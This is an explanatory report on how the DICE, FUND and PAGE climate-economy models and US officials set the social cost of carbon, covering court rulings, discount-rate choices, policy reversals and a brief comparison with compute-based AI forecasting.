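# How a few climate-economy models set the social cost of carbon, and whether AI forecasting repeats the pattern

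## The social cost of carbon, the three models and their makers

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present value, in dollars, of all future damage caused by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, minus any benefits, such as better harvests in cold regions. US agencies have used the SCC to value rules that cut emissions. If a fuel-economy standard for cars prevents a million tons of carbon dioxide emissions, the agency multiplies those tons by the SCC and counts the result among the rule's benefits. A higher SCC therefore makes strict rules easier to justify.

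Economists can't observe the social cost of carbon directly, so they compute it with integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that link the economy, emissions, the climate and the effects of warming. US officials relied on three of them, DICE, FUND and PAGE, for the federal estimates that began in 2010. Very few people built these models, and critics argue that the models' assumptions went unchallenged for too long.

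### How the calculation works

The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), a review that the government requested, describes the steps clearly. For the reference run, a modeler starts with projections of population, income and greenhouse-gas emissions. A simple climate component turns the emissions into a path of global temperature and sea level, and one or more damage functions turn that path into a dollar loss for each year.

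The modeler then adds a pulse of extra carbon dioxide in one year, changes nothing else and runs the model again. The second run is slightly warmer. Subtracting the damage in the reference run from the damage in the second run gives a long series of small yearly differences. The modeler discounts each difference back to the year of the pulse, adds them up and divides by the number of tons in the pulse. The result is the SCC for that year. The SCC is higher for later years because a ton emitted later adds warming to a world that is already warmer and has a larger economy to harm.

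A damage function is the equation that turns a given amount of warming into a loss of income or welfare, often a percentage of GDP. Each extra degree generally does more harm than the one before, as Mastrandrea explains in *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy*, but the three models differ in how steeply damage rises. The damage function is the weakest part of the models, as the modelers acknowledge. In *Climate change*, his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus (2018) called projecting impacts the most difficult task in the subject, harder than the physics and chemistry, and the one with the greatest uncertainties.

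The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists scale down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. The reduction compounds, so changing the rate by a percentage point or two makes a modest difference to the present value of damage ten years away and an enormous one to that of damage two centuries away. Because a ton of carbon dioxide does harm for a very long time, the rate strongly affects the SCC. One common way to set it, the Ramsey formula, takes into account both people's impatience and how much richer they expect later generations to be.

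### Three models, four names

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, published DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) in 1992. He designed it to find the schedule of emission cuts that best balances the cost of cutting against the damage avoided. Decker (2026), in *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)*, describes DICE as a string of modules, each passing one number to the next. A standard growth model produces output, output produces emissions, emissions build up in the air and raise the temperature, and the higher temperature reduces output. Nordhaus needed about 20 equations for all of this.

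Richard Tol, a Dutch economist, began FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) in the early 1990s. He was originally interested in transfers of capital between countries as part of climate policy, but the model grew into a detailed study of climate impacts. David Anthoff later joined him as co-developer. FUND has separate functions for farming, forestry, water, energy use, sea level, ecosystems, storms and several kinds of illness. In the model, vulnerability also changes with economic development. Growth makes farming less sensitive to warming, while urbanization makes heat more dangerous to health.

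Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991 for policymakers in Europe. To account for uncertainty, he gave the main parameters probability distributions instead of single values, so the model produces a range of results.

The National Academies compared the versions that US officials were using by the middle of the 2010s:

| | DICE 2010 | FUND 3.8 | PAGE09 |
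|---|---|---|---|
| Credited makers | William Nordhaus | Richard Tol and David Anthoff | Chris Hope |
| World regions | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Damage sectors | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| What damage depends on | Temperature, total income | Temperature and its rate of change, CO2 concentration, income, population and other factors | Temperature, total and per-person income |
| Catastrophic damage | Yes, as an expected cost | No | Yes, past an uncertain threshold |

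Four people, then, built the three models, not counting co-authors and assistants. Nordhaus, for example, built a regional version of DICE with Zili Yang and a probabilistic version with David Popp. Even with such collaborators included, each team had only a handful of people.

### Two kinds of integrated assessment model

DICE, FUND and PAGE are cost-benefit IAMs, small models that put a money value on climate damage. The term IAM also covers process-based models, such as IMAGE and MESSAGE, which represent energy systems and land use in detail. Large teams at research institutes maintain these models, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate-science body, draws on them for its emission scenarios. They are typically used to study how the world could hold warming to a given limit, and at what cost. In ordinary use, most of them contain no damage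 function and produce no SCC.

Critics and journalists often confuse the two kinds of model. When Nordhaus won the Nobel prize, Climate Home News ran the headline *Economics Nobel goes to inventor of models used in UN 1.5C report*, although the scenarios in that report came mainly from process-based models. The distinction matters because a complaint about small teams or thin damage estimates may be fair when applied to DICE but irrelevant to MESSAGE. Similarly, an objection to how much bioenergy a scenario contains has little bearing on the SCC.

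Four of the five scenarios that US officials used with DICE, FUND and PAGE are named after larger energy-economy models, including IMAGE and MESSAGE. So some of the federal SCC's inputs came from outside the group of four that supplied the damage functions.

### From critic of a world model to builder of one

Nordhaus earned his bachelor's degree at Yale in 1963 and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1967, then returned to Yale for the rest of his career. One of his early contributions to this field was an attack on a model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded the modeling method called system dynamics. Forrester's 1971 book *World Dynamics* described a computer model of the world's population, industry, resources and pollution, in which growth ended in collapse. A related model was the basis for the 1972 best-seller *The Limits to Growth*.

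Nordhaus's review, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", appeared in the *Economic Journal* in December 1973. He counted 43 variables in the model and objected that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies" (quoted in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems*, 2018).

Nordhaus detailed his objections to Forrester's model in an interview for *On Growth* by Oltmans (1974). The model assumed that population grew faster as people got richer, but almost every empirical study had found the reverse. It included no technical progress. It also had no prices, so nobody economized or switched to a substitute when a resource ran short. When Nordhaus replaced the rapid population growth with near-zero growth in a simplified version of the model, it produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen.

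Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that the population test was a mistake. Nordhaus had pulled out one relationship, between birth rates and living standards, and compared it with historical data in which many other things were changing at the same time. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates moved with income roughly as the data show. Ugo Bardi, the chemist who tells this story for Resilience, sides with Forrester and adds that the MIT modelers had calibrated their work to historical data but kept the data off their charts. (Bardi also states that the *Economic Journal* refused to print the reply. The excerpt from his own book offers this only as a probable inference.)

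The reply seriously weakens Nordhaus's point about population. It weakens the broader complaint less, because calibrating some constants is far from testing the equations. By 1992 Nordhaus had softened a little and granted that *Limits* seemed to have made some attempt to fit parts of its model to data.

The standards that Nordhaus set for other people in those years are more interesting here, because he later built a world model of his own. He told Oltmans that he would not build a model of a hundred untested equations, or one that seriously predicted events a hundred or two hundred years ahead. With a model as large as Forrester's, he said, "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built". In March 1975, fifteen months after the review, his research memorandum *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (Nordhaus, 1975) added that modelers had not finished their job until they could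 give at least a partial probability distribution for their results.

DICE easily meets the standard on size, but not on time horizon. Mathematically, DICE has no end date, and US officials used scenarios that ran to 2300. One could reasonably defend DICE as a tool for thinking by saying that it compares policies and does not predict the year 2200. That defense is weaker for the SCC, which is a sum over those distant years.

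The record on uncertainty is mixed. Gary Yohe (2026) recalls in *Remembering William D. Nordhaus* that he and Nordhaus built a small model in 1983 that tracked ten sources of uncertainty. Nordhaus and Popp's version of DICE was probabilistic, but modelers most often ran the standard DICE on best guesses. Hope's PAGE does better than the standard DICE by Nordhaus's own 1975 test.

Nordhaus's work towards DICE began in 1975 with a simple energy and climate model. He followed it with an analytical model, the 1983 model with Yohe and, in 1990, a static model with a damage function. DICE, in 1992, was the first to combine all the parts. According to *Economics of climate change and innovation* (2018), he told reporters that he chose the name deliberately, "to suggest that we are gambling with the future of our planet".

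DICE spread quickly. Only three years after it was published, Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, called it the best-known climate-economy model, though he worked in MIT's System Dynamics Group, the home of Forrester's method. DICE spread partly because Nordhaus released the code from the start, which was very unusual in economics at the time. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who knew Nordhaus for more than two decades, argues in Resources for the Future's *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins* that this openness did much to make DICE important, because anyone could modify the model or try out a scenario. It also let critics check the model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field was closed to outsiders.

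Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer. The prize committee called him the first person to create an integrated assessment model, which seems too strong. Hope's PAGE dates from 1991, and Stavins, an admirer of Nordhaus, says that such models already existed and that Nordhaus made a better one, as Henry Ford did with the car.

### Tributes and criticism

Nordhaus died of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, on 30 October 2026, aged 85. The economist Paul Krugman, once his research assistant, remembered him in *RIP Bill Nordhaus* (2026) as an inspiring teacher and first mentor. According to MIT News' summary, *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy*, the *New York Times* obituary credits his model with underpinning dozens of regulations around the world. Admirers and critics agree that his work was influential but disagree about whether it deserved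 to be.

Roberts (2026), a Marxist economist, gave the harshest of the November assessments in *William Nordhaus*, judging the assumptions in Nordhaus's models so poor that the models were close to useless for policy. Roberts complains in particular that many IAM estimates leave out catastrophic change and tipping points, the thresholds past which parts of the climate system shift abruptly. But of the three SCC models, only FUND has no catastrophic damage. PAGE has a threshold that triggers it, and Nordhaus included an allowance for abrupt change in DICE. The better objection is that DICE spreads the expected cost of catastrophe over a smooth curve, so no run of the standard model contains a catastrophe.

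Decker's criticism is harder to answer, partly because Decker thinks the framework is right. Because one number passes between modules, a reader can see which assumption drives the result. Decker objects that too much of the evidence behind the damage numbers rests on the observation that warm countries are poorer than cold ones, when countries such as Norway and Nigeria differ in more than temperature. If Decker is correct, the most important link in DICE has a milder form of the fault that Nordhaus found in Forrester's work in 1973, a clear structure resting on thin data.

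### The charge

Political scientists call experts who shape policy in this way an epistemic community. Peter Haas defined the term in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes what, tests of sound knowledge and a policy aim. Haas expected such networks to gain influence when governments face problems too technical and uncertain to judge unaided, as an agency does when it needs a dollar value for a ton of carbon. The term does not imply that the experts are few, that they always agree or that they are wrong.

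The charge against the makers of the SCC models is more specific, and it has three parts:

1. Few people built the models.
2. Those people had a large influence on policy.
3. Serious challenge to their damage estimates and to the discount rates came late.

The credits on the models largely settle the first part, though it also matters whether the four people disagree or copy one another. The second depends on what officials did with the models. The third is the hardest to pin down, because it depends on what "late" means. Outsiders were examining these models early. Fiddaman was doing so in 1995, and in March 2009, before the first government-wide SCC, the Pew Center on Global Climate Change gathered 75 experts to discuss how far the results of such models depend on uncertain assumptions. Mastrandrea's review, which followed from that workshop, examined the climate, damage and discounting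 assumptions of all three models. So "late" has to mean that the objections took too long to change the numbers officials used, not that nobody objected.

Critics make the same charge about AI forecasting because many published forecasts rely on a few compute-based models, which predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when enough computing power to train it will be available. These models also came from small groups and share uncertain inputs, so one early error could spread to many forecasts before anyone outside those groups checked it.

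## Official records: how three models became the US government's method

The record of how US officials used DICE, FUND and PAGE begins with a lawsuit about trucks and is fairly full, drawing on court rulings, technical documents, audits and insiders' recollections.

### The court ruling of 2008

In April 2006 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued new fuel-economy standards for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. It set them by cost-benefit analysis, adding fuel-saving technology in its calculations until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. The agency put dollar values on crashes, noise, congestion and energy security but not on lower carbon dioxide emissions, arguing that published estimates varied too widely. Several states and environmental groups sued.

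In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the agency and ordered it to include a value for carbon. NHTSA's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that estimates started at $3 per ton of carbon, but insisted that the agency had assigned no value, which was different from assigning a value of zero. The judges saw no difference and wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

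A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose work NHTSA relied on elsewhere, had used a value of $50 per ton of carbon, or $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated that this value would raise the 2011 target by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. NHTSA planned to raise the target by only 1.5 miles per gallon in total from 2008 to 2011. If the calculation is roughly right, even a modest carbon value could noticeably change a standard.

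The court did not choose a number or a model, but the evidence already included work from the small circle of modelers. To argue for $50, the environmental groups cited a 2005 survey in which Richard Tol, the creator of FUND, reviewed 28 studies.

### A different number in every agency

Before 2008, federal cost-benefit analyses put no value on carbon dioxide cuts, according to Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis*. Agencies then improvised their own values, several of which Metcalf and Stock (2017) trace in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*. In May 2008 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed $7 per ton, the average of a global estimate of $14 and a domestic estimate of zero. By October it had moved to $2 for damage in the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Environmental Protection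 Agency (EPA) meanwhile published global values of $40 and $68.

NHTSA's $33 and the EPA's two figures all came from Tol's 2008 review of published estimates. NHTSA averaged all 125 estimates in the review. The EPA kept only studies finished since 1995 and separated them by discount rate. Officials could get quite different numbers from one economist's list, so the case for a common method was strong.

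In 2009 the Obama administration convened the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (IWG) to supply a figure. The IWG's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains that the group first set interim values by averaging published estimates from the latest versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND, without doing any original analysis. The averages were $33 at a discount rate of about 3 percent and $5 at about 5 percent, and the central value, $19, was the midpoint between them. Agencies used these figures in several rules, so the three models were in official use before the group had done the fuller study that was supposed to justify a method.

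### What the working group decided in 2010

The Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), both part of the president's executive office, ran the IWG. Four other White House offices took part, as did the EPA and the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and the Treasury.

The IWG briefly justified its choice of models by noting that researchers often cited the three in peer-reviewed work and that the IPCC had used them in its assessment. It added that some other models represented the science better but did not connect physical effects to economic losses. This is a reasonable argument for using DICE, FUND and PAGE in 2010, since few alternatives could produce the required number. But it relies partly on the models' prominence, and the group did not claim that their damage estimates had passed any test.

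The group gave each model equal weight. It then fed all three the same inputs:

- **Climate sensitivity.** This is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The group consulted several of the IPCC's lead authors and compared four probability distributions before choosing one with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C.
- **Scenarios.** The group took five paths for population, income and emissions from a Stanford modeling exercise. Four assumed no major new climate policy, and the fifth assumed that the world would stabilize greenhouse gases at a fairly low level.
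- **Discount rates.** The group used constant rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent a year.
- **Time horizon.** Left to their defaults, PAGE stopped in 2200, DICE in 2595 and FUND in 3000. The group ran all of them to 2300, extending the scenarios itself beyond 2100.

The group also decided to count damage worldwide, departing from the earlier emphasis on harm within the United States. It reasoned that a ton emitted in the United States warms the whole planet, and that the country was asking others to cut their emissions too. It gave no extra weight to losses in poor countries.

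Officials at the EPA ran each model 10,000 times for every scenario, drawing a new climate sensitivity each time. This produced 150,000 estimates for each discount rate, by the National Academies' count. The group averaged the estimates at each rate to get three of its four official values, which were $5, $21 and $35 for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, at rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 percent. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at 3 percent, meant to represent worse damage than expected. The group called $21 its central value but asked agencies to consider the full range. Johnson and Hope (2012) point out that it did not require agencies to use any particular value.

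The averages hide a large disagreement. The IWG published results for each model and scenario, and averaging them over the five scenarios gives the following values for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars:

| | 5 percent | 3 percent | 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.9 | $49.4 |
| FUND | −$1.4 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| Equal-weight average | $4.7 | $21.4 | $35.1 |

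At a 5 percent discount rate, an extra ton of carbon dioxide is slightly beneficial in FUND, because the model includes early gains, such as faster crop growth, and a high rate shrinks the present value of later losses. At 3 percent, PAGE's estimate is five times FUND's. Lowering the rate from 5 to 2.5 percent multiplies the average of the three models' estimates by about seven and a half. The choice of either model or rate can therefore determine whether a rule looks worthwhile.

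### Who set the discount rate, and who set the damage

Critics sometimes hold the modeling teams responsible for the whole calculation, including the discount rates. The records divide the responsibility quite clearly:

| Part of the calculation | Who decided it |
|---|---|
| Damage functions | The modelers; the IWG left them unchanged |
| Carbon cycle and most other model equations | The modelers |
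| Climate sensitivity | The IWG, from IPCC findings |
| Population, income and emissions | The IWG, from outside energy-economy models |
| Discount rates | The IWG, from OMB guidance, market returns and published research |
| Equal weights, end date, global scope | The IWG |

The IWG, not the modeling teams, set the discounting convention. Each team had discounted in its own way, using the Ramsey formula and letting the rate vary with economic growth. The IWG replaced these methods with constant rates. Its central rate of 3 percent matched Circular A-4, OMB's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and was close to the after-tax return on government bonds, which the group put at 2.7 percent. It set the upper rate by subtracting tax from the long-run return on stocks, about 7 percent. It set the lower rate by averaging two results, 2.2 and 2.8 percent, from a study by Richard Newell and William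 Pizer on uncertain future interest rates.

The official discount rate also raised the SCC above what Nordhaus, the best-known modeler, would have estimated. In his 2008 version of DICE, he set impatience at 1.5 percent a year and η, the measure of how quickly extra income loses value, at 2. With growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year, these settings imply a discount rate of 4.5 to 5.5 percent, but the IWG chose 3 percent as its central rate. The IWG calculated that Nordhaus's published work implied an SCC of about $9 for 2010. At 3 percent, DICE gave about $28.

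The modelers arguably had some indirect influence on the discount rates, although OMB's 3 percent rate was already in place in 2003, in guidance that covered every kind of federal regulation. The group relied mainly on what it called the descriptive approach, which infers the discount rate from market behavior and was also Nordhaus's general approach. It cited Nordhaus, Tol and Anthoff, among others, when it reviewed plausible values for the Ramsey formula.

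For damages, the IWG wrote that it relied on "the IAM modelers' current best judgments" and could find no better approach short of starting its own research program. It examined four candidate distributions for climate sensitivity and spent several pages on discounting, but it offered no alternative damage function. Its modest changes to DICE, such as fixing the share of income that people save, made the model follow the outside scenarios and did not change the damage equation.

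The group reported that at low levels of warming, FUND's damage estimate lay below the 5th percentile of PAGE's range, while DICE's lay near the 95th. It called for a thorough review of damage functions, described its estimates as provisional and set a goal of revisiting them within two years. The EPA and the Energy Department soon held workshops on the problem and published a summary, *Improving the Assessment and Valuation of Climate Change Impacts for Policy* (2011). Officials therefore recognized the main objection to the damage estimates from the start, but kept using the estimates while they waited for better ones.

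### The 2013 update

When the IWG revised its values in 2013, it used new versions of the three models but kept its other modeling decisions, including the weights, scenarios, climate sensitivity and discount rates. *Omitted Damages*, a report on what the models leave out, lists the versions used in 2010 as DICE-2007, FUND 3.5 and PAGE2002. The 2013 revision used DICE 2010, FUND 3.8 and PAGE09.

The values nevertheless rose by about half, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The central value for a ton emitted in 2020 went from $26 to about $42 in 2007 dollars. The $42 figure includes a small correction made in July 2015. Similar corrections lowered the central value for 2050 from $71 to $69. Metcalf and Stock attribute the rise partly to revised damage functions and to the separate treatment of sea-level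 rise in DICE and PAGE.

This is the clearest evidence in the official record that the teams influenced the government's estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide. The estimate rose by half because a few academics had rewritten their models, even though the government changed none of its own assumptions. The academics had published the new versions in peer-reviewed journals, which is some protection, but the IWG did not independently check whether the new damage estimates were better than the old ones.

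The update also made the average depend more on one model. For a ton emitted in 2020, at a 3 percent discount rate, the results that the National Academies reprint average about $68 in PAGE, $38 in DICE and $19 in FUND. PAGE therefore supplied more than half of the official central value. Much of PAGE's contribution came from rare but very bad outcomes. In one scenario, its average was $87 although half of its runs gave $36 or less. Even with equal weights, the model with the longest tail of high damage, in this case Chris Hope's PAGE, affects the average most.

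### How the number settled in

By GAO's count, agencies published dozens of regulatory actions with various SCC estimates between 2008 and 2014. These included appliance efficiency standards and fuel-economy rules.

GAO found that the IWG made its key decisions by consensus, relied on existing literature and models, and disclosed the main limitations. The group was informal, and OMB staff told GAO that no rule required such groups to document their proceedings. The technical document recorded the major issues, so outsiders could see what the group had chosen and why, but not who had argued for what. GAO did not evaluate the quality of the approach, so its findings don't show whether the models deserved their role.

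The public had been able to comment on individual rules that used the values. In November 2013, OMB asked for comments on the technical document itself, and it published its response twenty months later in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2015). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2014), a free-market advocacy group, used its comments to ask OMB to disband the IWG. It argued that the SCC existed only in computer models and that the IWG's work exaggerated what anyone could know about it.

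Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who ran OMB's regulatory review office from September 2009 to August 2012, writes in *On Not Revisiting Official Discount Rates* (2014) that any reconsideration of an official discount rate has to pass a demanding internal review, and that the need for consensus adds further obstacles. A dozen offices had agreed on rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent, which would stand unless an official persuaded the others to restart the argument. In *Changing Climate Change, 2009-2016* (2018), his account of the period, Sunstein warns readers to allow for his own role in it.

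The SCC became a policy convention in this way, which could have happened even if no one believed the discount rates or the damage functions were right. The government is also responsible for much of the delay, because officials kept their own discount rates unchanged while the modelers revised their equations between 2010 and 2013.

In 2016, a court upheld the government's use of the SCC estimates. Makers of commercial refrigerators had challenged an Energy Department efficiency rule, partly because it relied on them. E&E News' *Court rules for DOE, upholding Obama's social cost of carbon* reports that the manufacturers cited US Chamber of Commerce objections that the estimates were arbitrary, that officials had shaped them behind closed doors and that the inputs lacked peer review. The manufacturers also objected that the department had compared global benefits with purely national costs.

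The Seventh Circuit rejected the challenge in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (2016). It held that the department had the authority to consider the SCC and that its determination of the value was not arbitrary or capricious. On the global question, the judges accepted that carbon released in the United States affects the climate everywhere, and noted that the companies had not identified any global costs that the department should also have counted.

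That ruling mattered for the SCC's legal standing, but it is weak evidence for the models. A court reviewing a rule in this way decides whether the agency acted reasonably on the record before it, not whether DICE has the right damage function. Together, the 2008 and 2016 rulings required agencies to take the benefit seriously and let them use the IWG's figures, but no one in court tested the equations behind those figures.

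### From $50 to $7 and back

In March 2017 President Trump's Executive Order 13783 disbanded the IWG and withdrew its documents. The EPA then produced interim values that counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Circular A-4 recommends the 7 percent rate for rules that displace private investment. The IWG had left that rate out, reasoning that its models measure damage as lost consumption, for which a lower rate is appropriate.

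GAO found in 2020 that, at a 3 percent discount rate, the value for a ton emitted in 2020 had fallen from $50 to $7 in 2018 dollars. Because the rate was the same, the drop came from counting only domestic damage. Using a 7 percent rate lowered the value further. The domestic share, about 14 percent, is near the middle of the 7 to 23 percent range that the IWG gave in 2010 and called highly speculative.

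The EPA made this change with the same three models. In 2017 officials changed only their assumptions, and the SCC fell by six-sevenths. In 2013 they had kept their assumptions fixed, and updates to the models raised it by half. The modeling teams' equations strongly affected the official value, but officials could move it further by deciding whose losses to count.

Sunstein (2021) argues in *The Arithmetic of Climate Change* that a domestic figure like the one adopted in 2017 would be difficult to defend in court, and a 7 percent discount rate exceedingly difficult. A federal court in California had already faulted the domestic-only approach in 2020, when it struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks.

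President Biden re-established the IWG on his first day in office, and in February 2021 it issued interim values. The central figure was $51 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. This was the old estimate adjusted for inflation, with the same models, scenarios and three discount rates, so the official number in 2021 still relied on a 2010 version of DICE and a 2009 version of PAGE. In 2023 the EPA published a separate estimate of $190, using a new method.

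### The end of a uniform federal value

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the IWG for the second time and withdrew everything it had issued. On 5 May, Clark (2025) told agencies in OMB memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate. He said they should analyze greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and even then should generally not convert them into dollars. He expected the cases that still need a dollar value to be "few to none". For those, the executive order directs agencies back to Circular A-4.

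Jeffrey Bossert Clark, who signed the memo as acting head of OMB's regulatory review office, had been one of the lawyers for the refrigerator companies in *Zero Zone*. The court rejected his argument in 2016, but it prevailed nine years later in the memo he signed.

Clark justifies the decision by listing uncertainties, including future growth, population, technology and the discount rate. These uncertainties are real, and the IWG had discussed most of them in 2010. But he also lists whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which scientists do not seriously dispute. A larger problem is that leaving a benefit out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero. NHTSA argued from uncertainty in 2006, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. Under the memo, if an appeals court requires a dollar value, agencies are to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence",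 the practice of declining to follow a circuit court's ruling in other cases.

Lisa Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who had helped lead the first IWG, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy. Greenstone had a stake in the matter, but the memo's remedy goes well beyond its complaint, because doubts about a discount rate are a reason to show a range of values, as the IWG had done.

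The memo binds only federal agencies, and some states had written the SCC into their own law. Washington's Clean Energy Transformation Act of 2019 requires electric utilities to include the cost of emissions when they plan new supply. It specifies the values in the 2.5 percent discount rate column of a table in the IWG's August 2016 document. New York's climate law of the same year required the state's environmental agency to set its own value, and the agency chose a central discount rate of 2 percent, which gave about $125 for a ton emitted in 2020. In 2026, state law thus still uses a federal method that the federal government has abandoned. Washington's law also keeps the 2009 and 2010 versions of the models in use, because the legislature named a document and not a procedure for updating it.

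### What Britain did instead

Britain had begun to adopt a similar method. Its government commissioned studies of the SCC, some of which American campaigners put before the Ninth Circuit. In 2007 it adopted a "shadow price of carbon" drawn from the Stern Review, an official report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review had used Hope's PAGE.

In July 2009, seven months before the IWG published its method, the British government stopped basing its carbon values on damage estimates. Parliament had already set a legal target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050. Officials estimated what it would cost to meet the country's targets and set the value of a ton at the cost of the most expensive cut needed. For sectors outside the European carbon market, this gave £60 for 2020. The values for all sectors were to reach £200 by 2050. In 2021, after Parliament had tightened the target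 to net zero, a revision raised the 2020 figure to about £240.

A value of this kind needs no damage function. The discount rate for the distant future also matters much less, because the calculation ends when the country meets its target instead of adding up harm over three centuries. But it needs a model of what emission cuts cost, and those models also rely on disputed assumptions.

The British example shows that a government could do without DICE, FUND and PAGE, but the United States might not have been able to copy it easily. Congress had set no national emissions target from which to calculate a value. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies must weigh a rule's benefits against its costs, and the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide is the damage avoided. Sunstein thinks an SCC calculated from a target would be hard to defend in an American court. The British method also takes the target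 as given. Officials can use it to judge whether a proposed rule is a cheap way to meet the target, but not whether the target is too strict or too lax, which is what Nordhaus built DICE to assess.

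## Discounting: the theory and what changing the rate does

The IWG set aside the Ramsey formula in favor of constant discount rates. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published the reasoning behind the formula in 1928 while working out how much of its income a nation should save. Most economists who argue about discounting climate damage accept the formula but disagree about what numbers to put into it.

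### The Ramsey formula

The formula is

r = δ + ηg

where r is the yearly discount rate on consumption, meaning goods and services valued in dollars. The right-hand side gives two different reasons to count a dollar of future damage for less than a dollar of damage today.

The first reason, δ, is impatience, which economists also call pure time preference. It reduces the weight of people's well-being only because they live later. At a δ of 1.5 percent a year, a given amount of well-being a century from now counts about 23 percent as much as the same amount today, however rich or poor the people are.

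The second reason, ηg, is that later generations will probably be richer. Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people consume more. To someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. If consumption grows 2 percent a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as people do today. An extra dollar would be worth about a seventh as much to them as to people today if η is 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η is 2. If future people were poorer, g would be negative and this term would raise the value of future damage.

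The economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) treats δ and η as separate ethical choices. The first is how to trade the well-being of future generations against our own, and the second is how to trade well-being between people regardless of when they live. In the standard formula, η also measures how strongly people dislike risk, so one number has to represent attitudes to risk, to inequality between generations and to inequality among people alive today. A value that seems sensible for one of these may look odd for another.

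δ and η both directly affect the SCC in DICE. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review that uses DICE-2016 as its example, defines the SCC as the rate at which society could trade emissions against consumption without changing total welfare. DICE uses δ and η to calculate that welfare.

### A hundred dollars of damage, a century away

To find the present value of damage t years away, an economist divides it by (1 + r) multiplied by itself t times. For $100 of damage, the results are:

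| Discount rate | 10 years away | 100 years away | 200 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percent | $87 | $25 | $6.20 |
| 2 percent | $82 | $14 | $1.91 |
| 3 percent | $74 | $5 | 27 cents |
| 5 percent | $61 | 76 cents | About half a cent |
| 7 percent | $51 | 12 cents | About a hundredth of a cent |

For damage ten years away, the lowest rate in the table gives a value 1.7 times that given by the highest rate, but for damage a century away, the value is more than 200 times as large.

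The SCC is less sensitive to the discount rate than the present value of damage a century away, because an extra ton of carbon dioxide does some of its harm within a few decades. Cutting the rate from 5 to 2.5 percent makes damage a century away count about eleven times as much, but it multiplied the IWG's average SCC by only about seven and a half.

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that choosing a discount rate of 1.4 percent instead of 6 percent has the same effect as multiplying the estimated damage a century from now by 100. He judged the uncertainty about how to discount damage a century or two away to be roughly ten times as large as the uncertainty about the damage itself. This is compatible with Nordhaus's view that damage is the hardest part to estimate. The evidence for the damage functions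 may well be worse, but the discount rate affects the result more.

### Market returns or ethics

Economists choose values for the formula in two ways. Those who take the descriptive approach infer them from how people actually save and invest. Those who take the prescriptive approach argue for them on ethical grounds. The best-known choices are:

| | δ | η | Growth | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
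| William Cline, 1992 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Stern Review, 2006 | 0.1 percent | 1 | 1.3 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Nordhaus, 2008 version of DICE | 1.5 percent | 2 | 1.5 to 2 percent | 4.5 to 5.5 percent |
| Weitzman's guess at most economists' view, 2007 | 2 percent | 2 | 2 percent | 6 percent |

Nordhaus took the descriptive approach and chose δ and η so that the return on capital in DICE roughly matched the return in real markets. The best argument for this approach is that spending on emission cuts competes with other investments. A dollar invested at 5 percent grows to about $131 in a century. If spending it on emission cuts would prevent $100 of damage a century from now, people living then would be better off inheriting the investment.

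This argument is strong when someone will actually invest the money and pass on the proceeds, but weaker when nobody does or when money can't replace what warming destroys. Weitzman, who was broadly on the market side, conceded that it is hard to imagine an investment that would compensate people for lost species and ecosystems.

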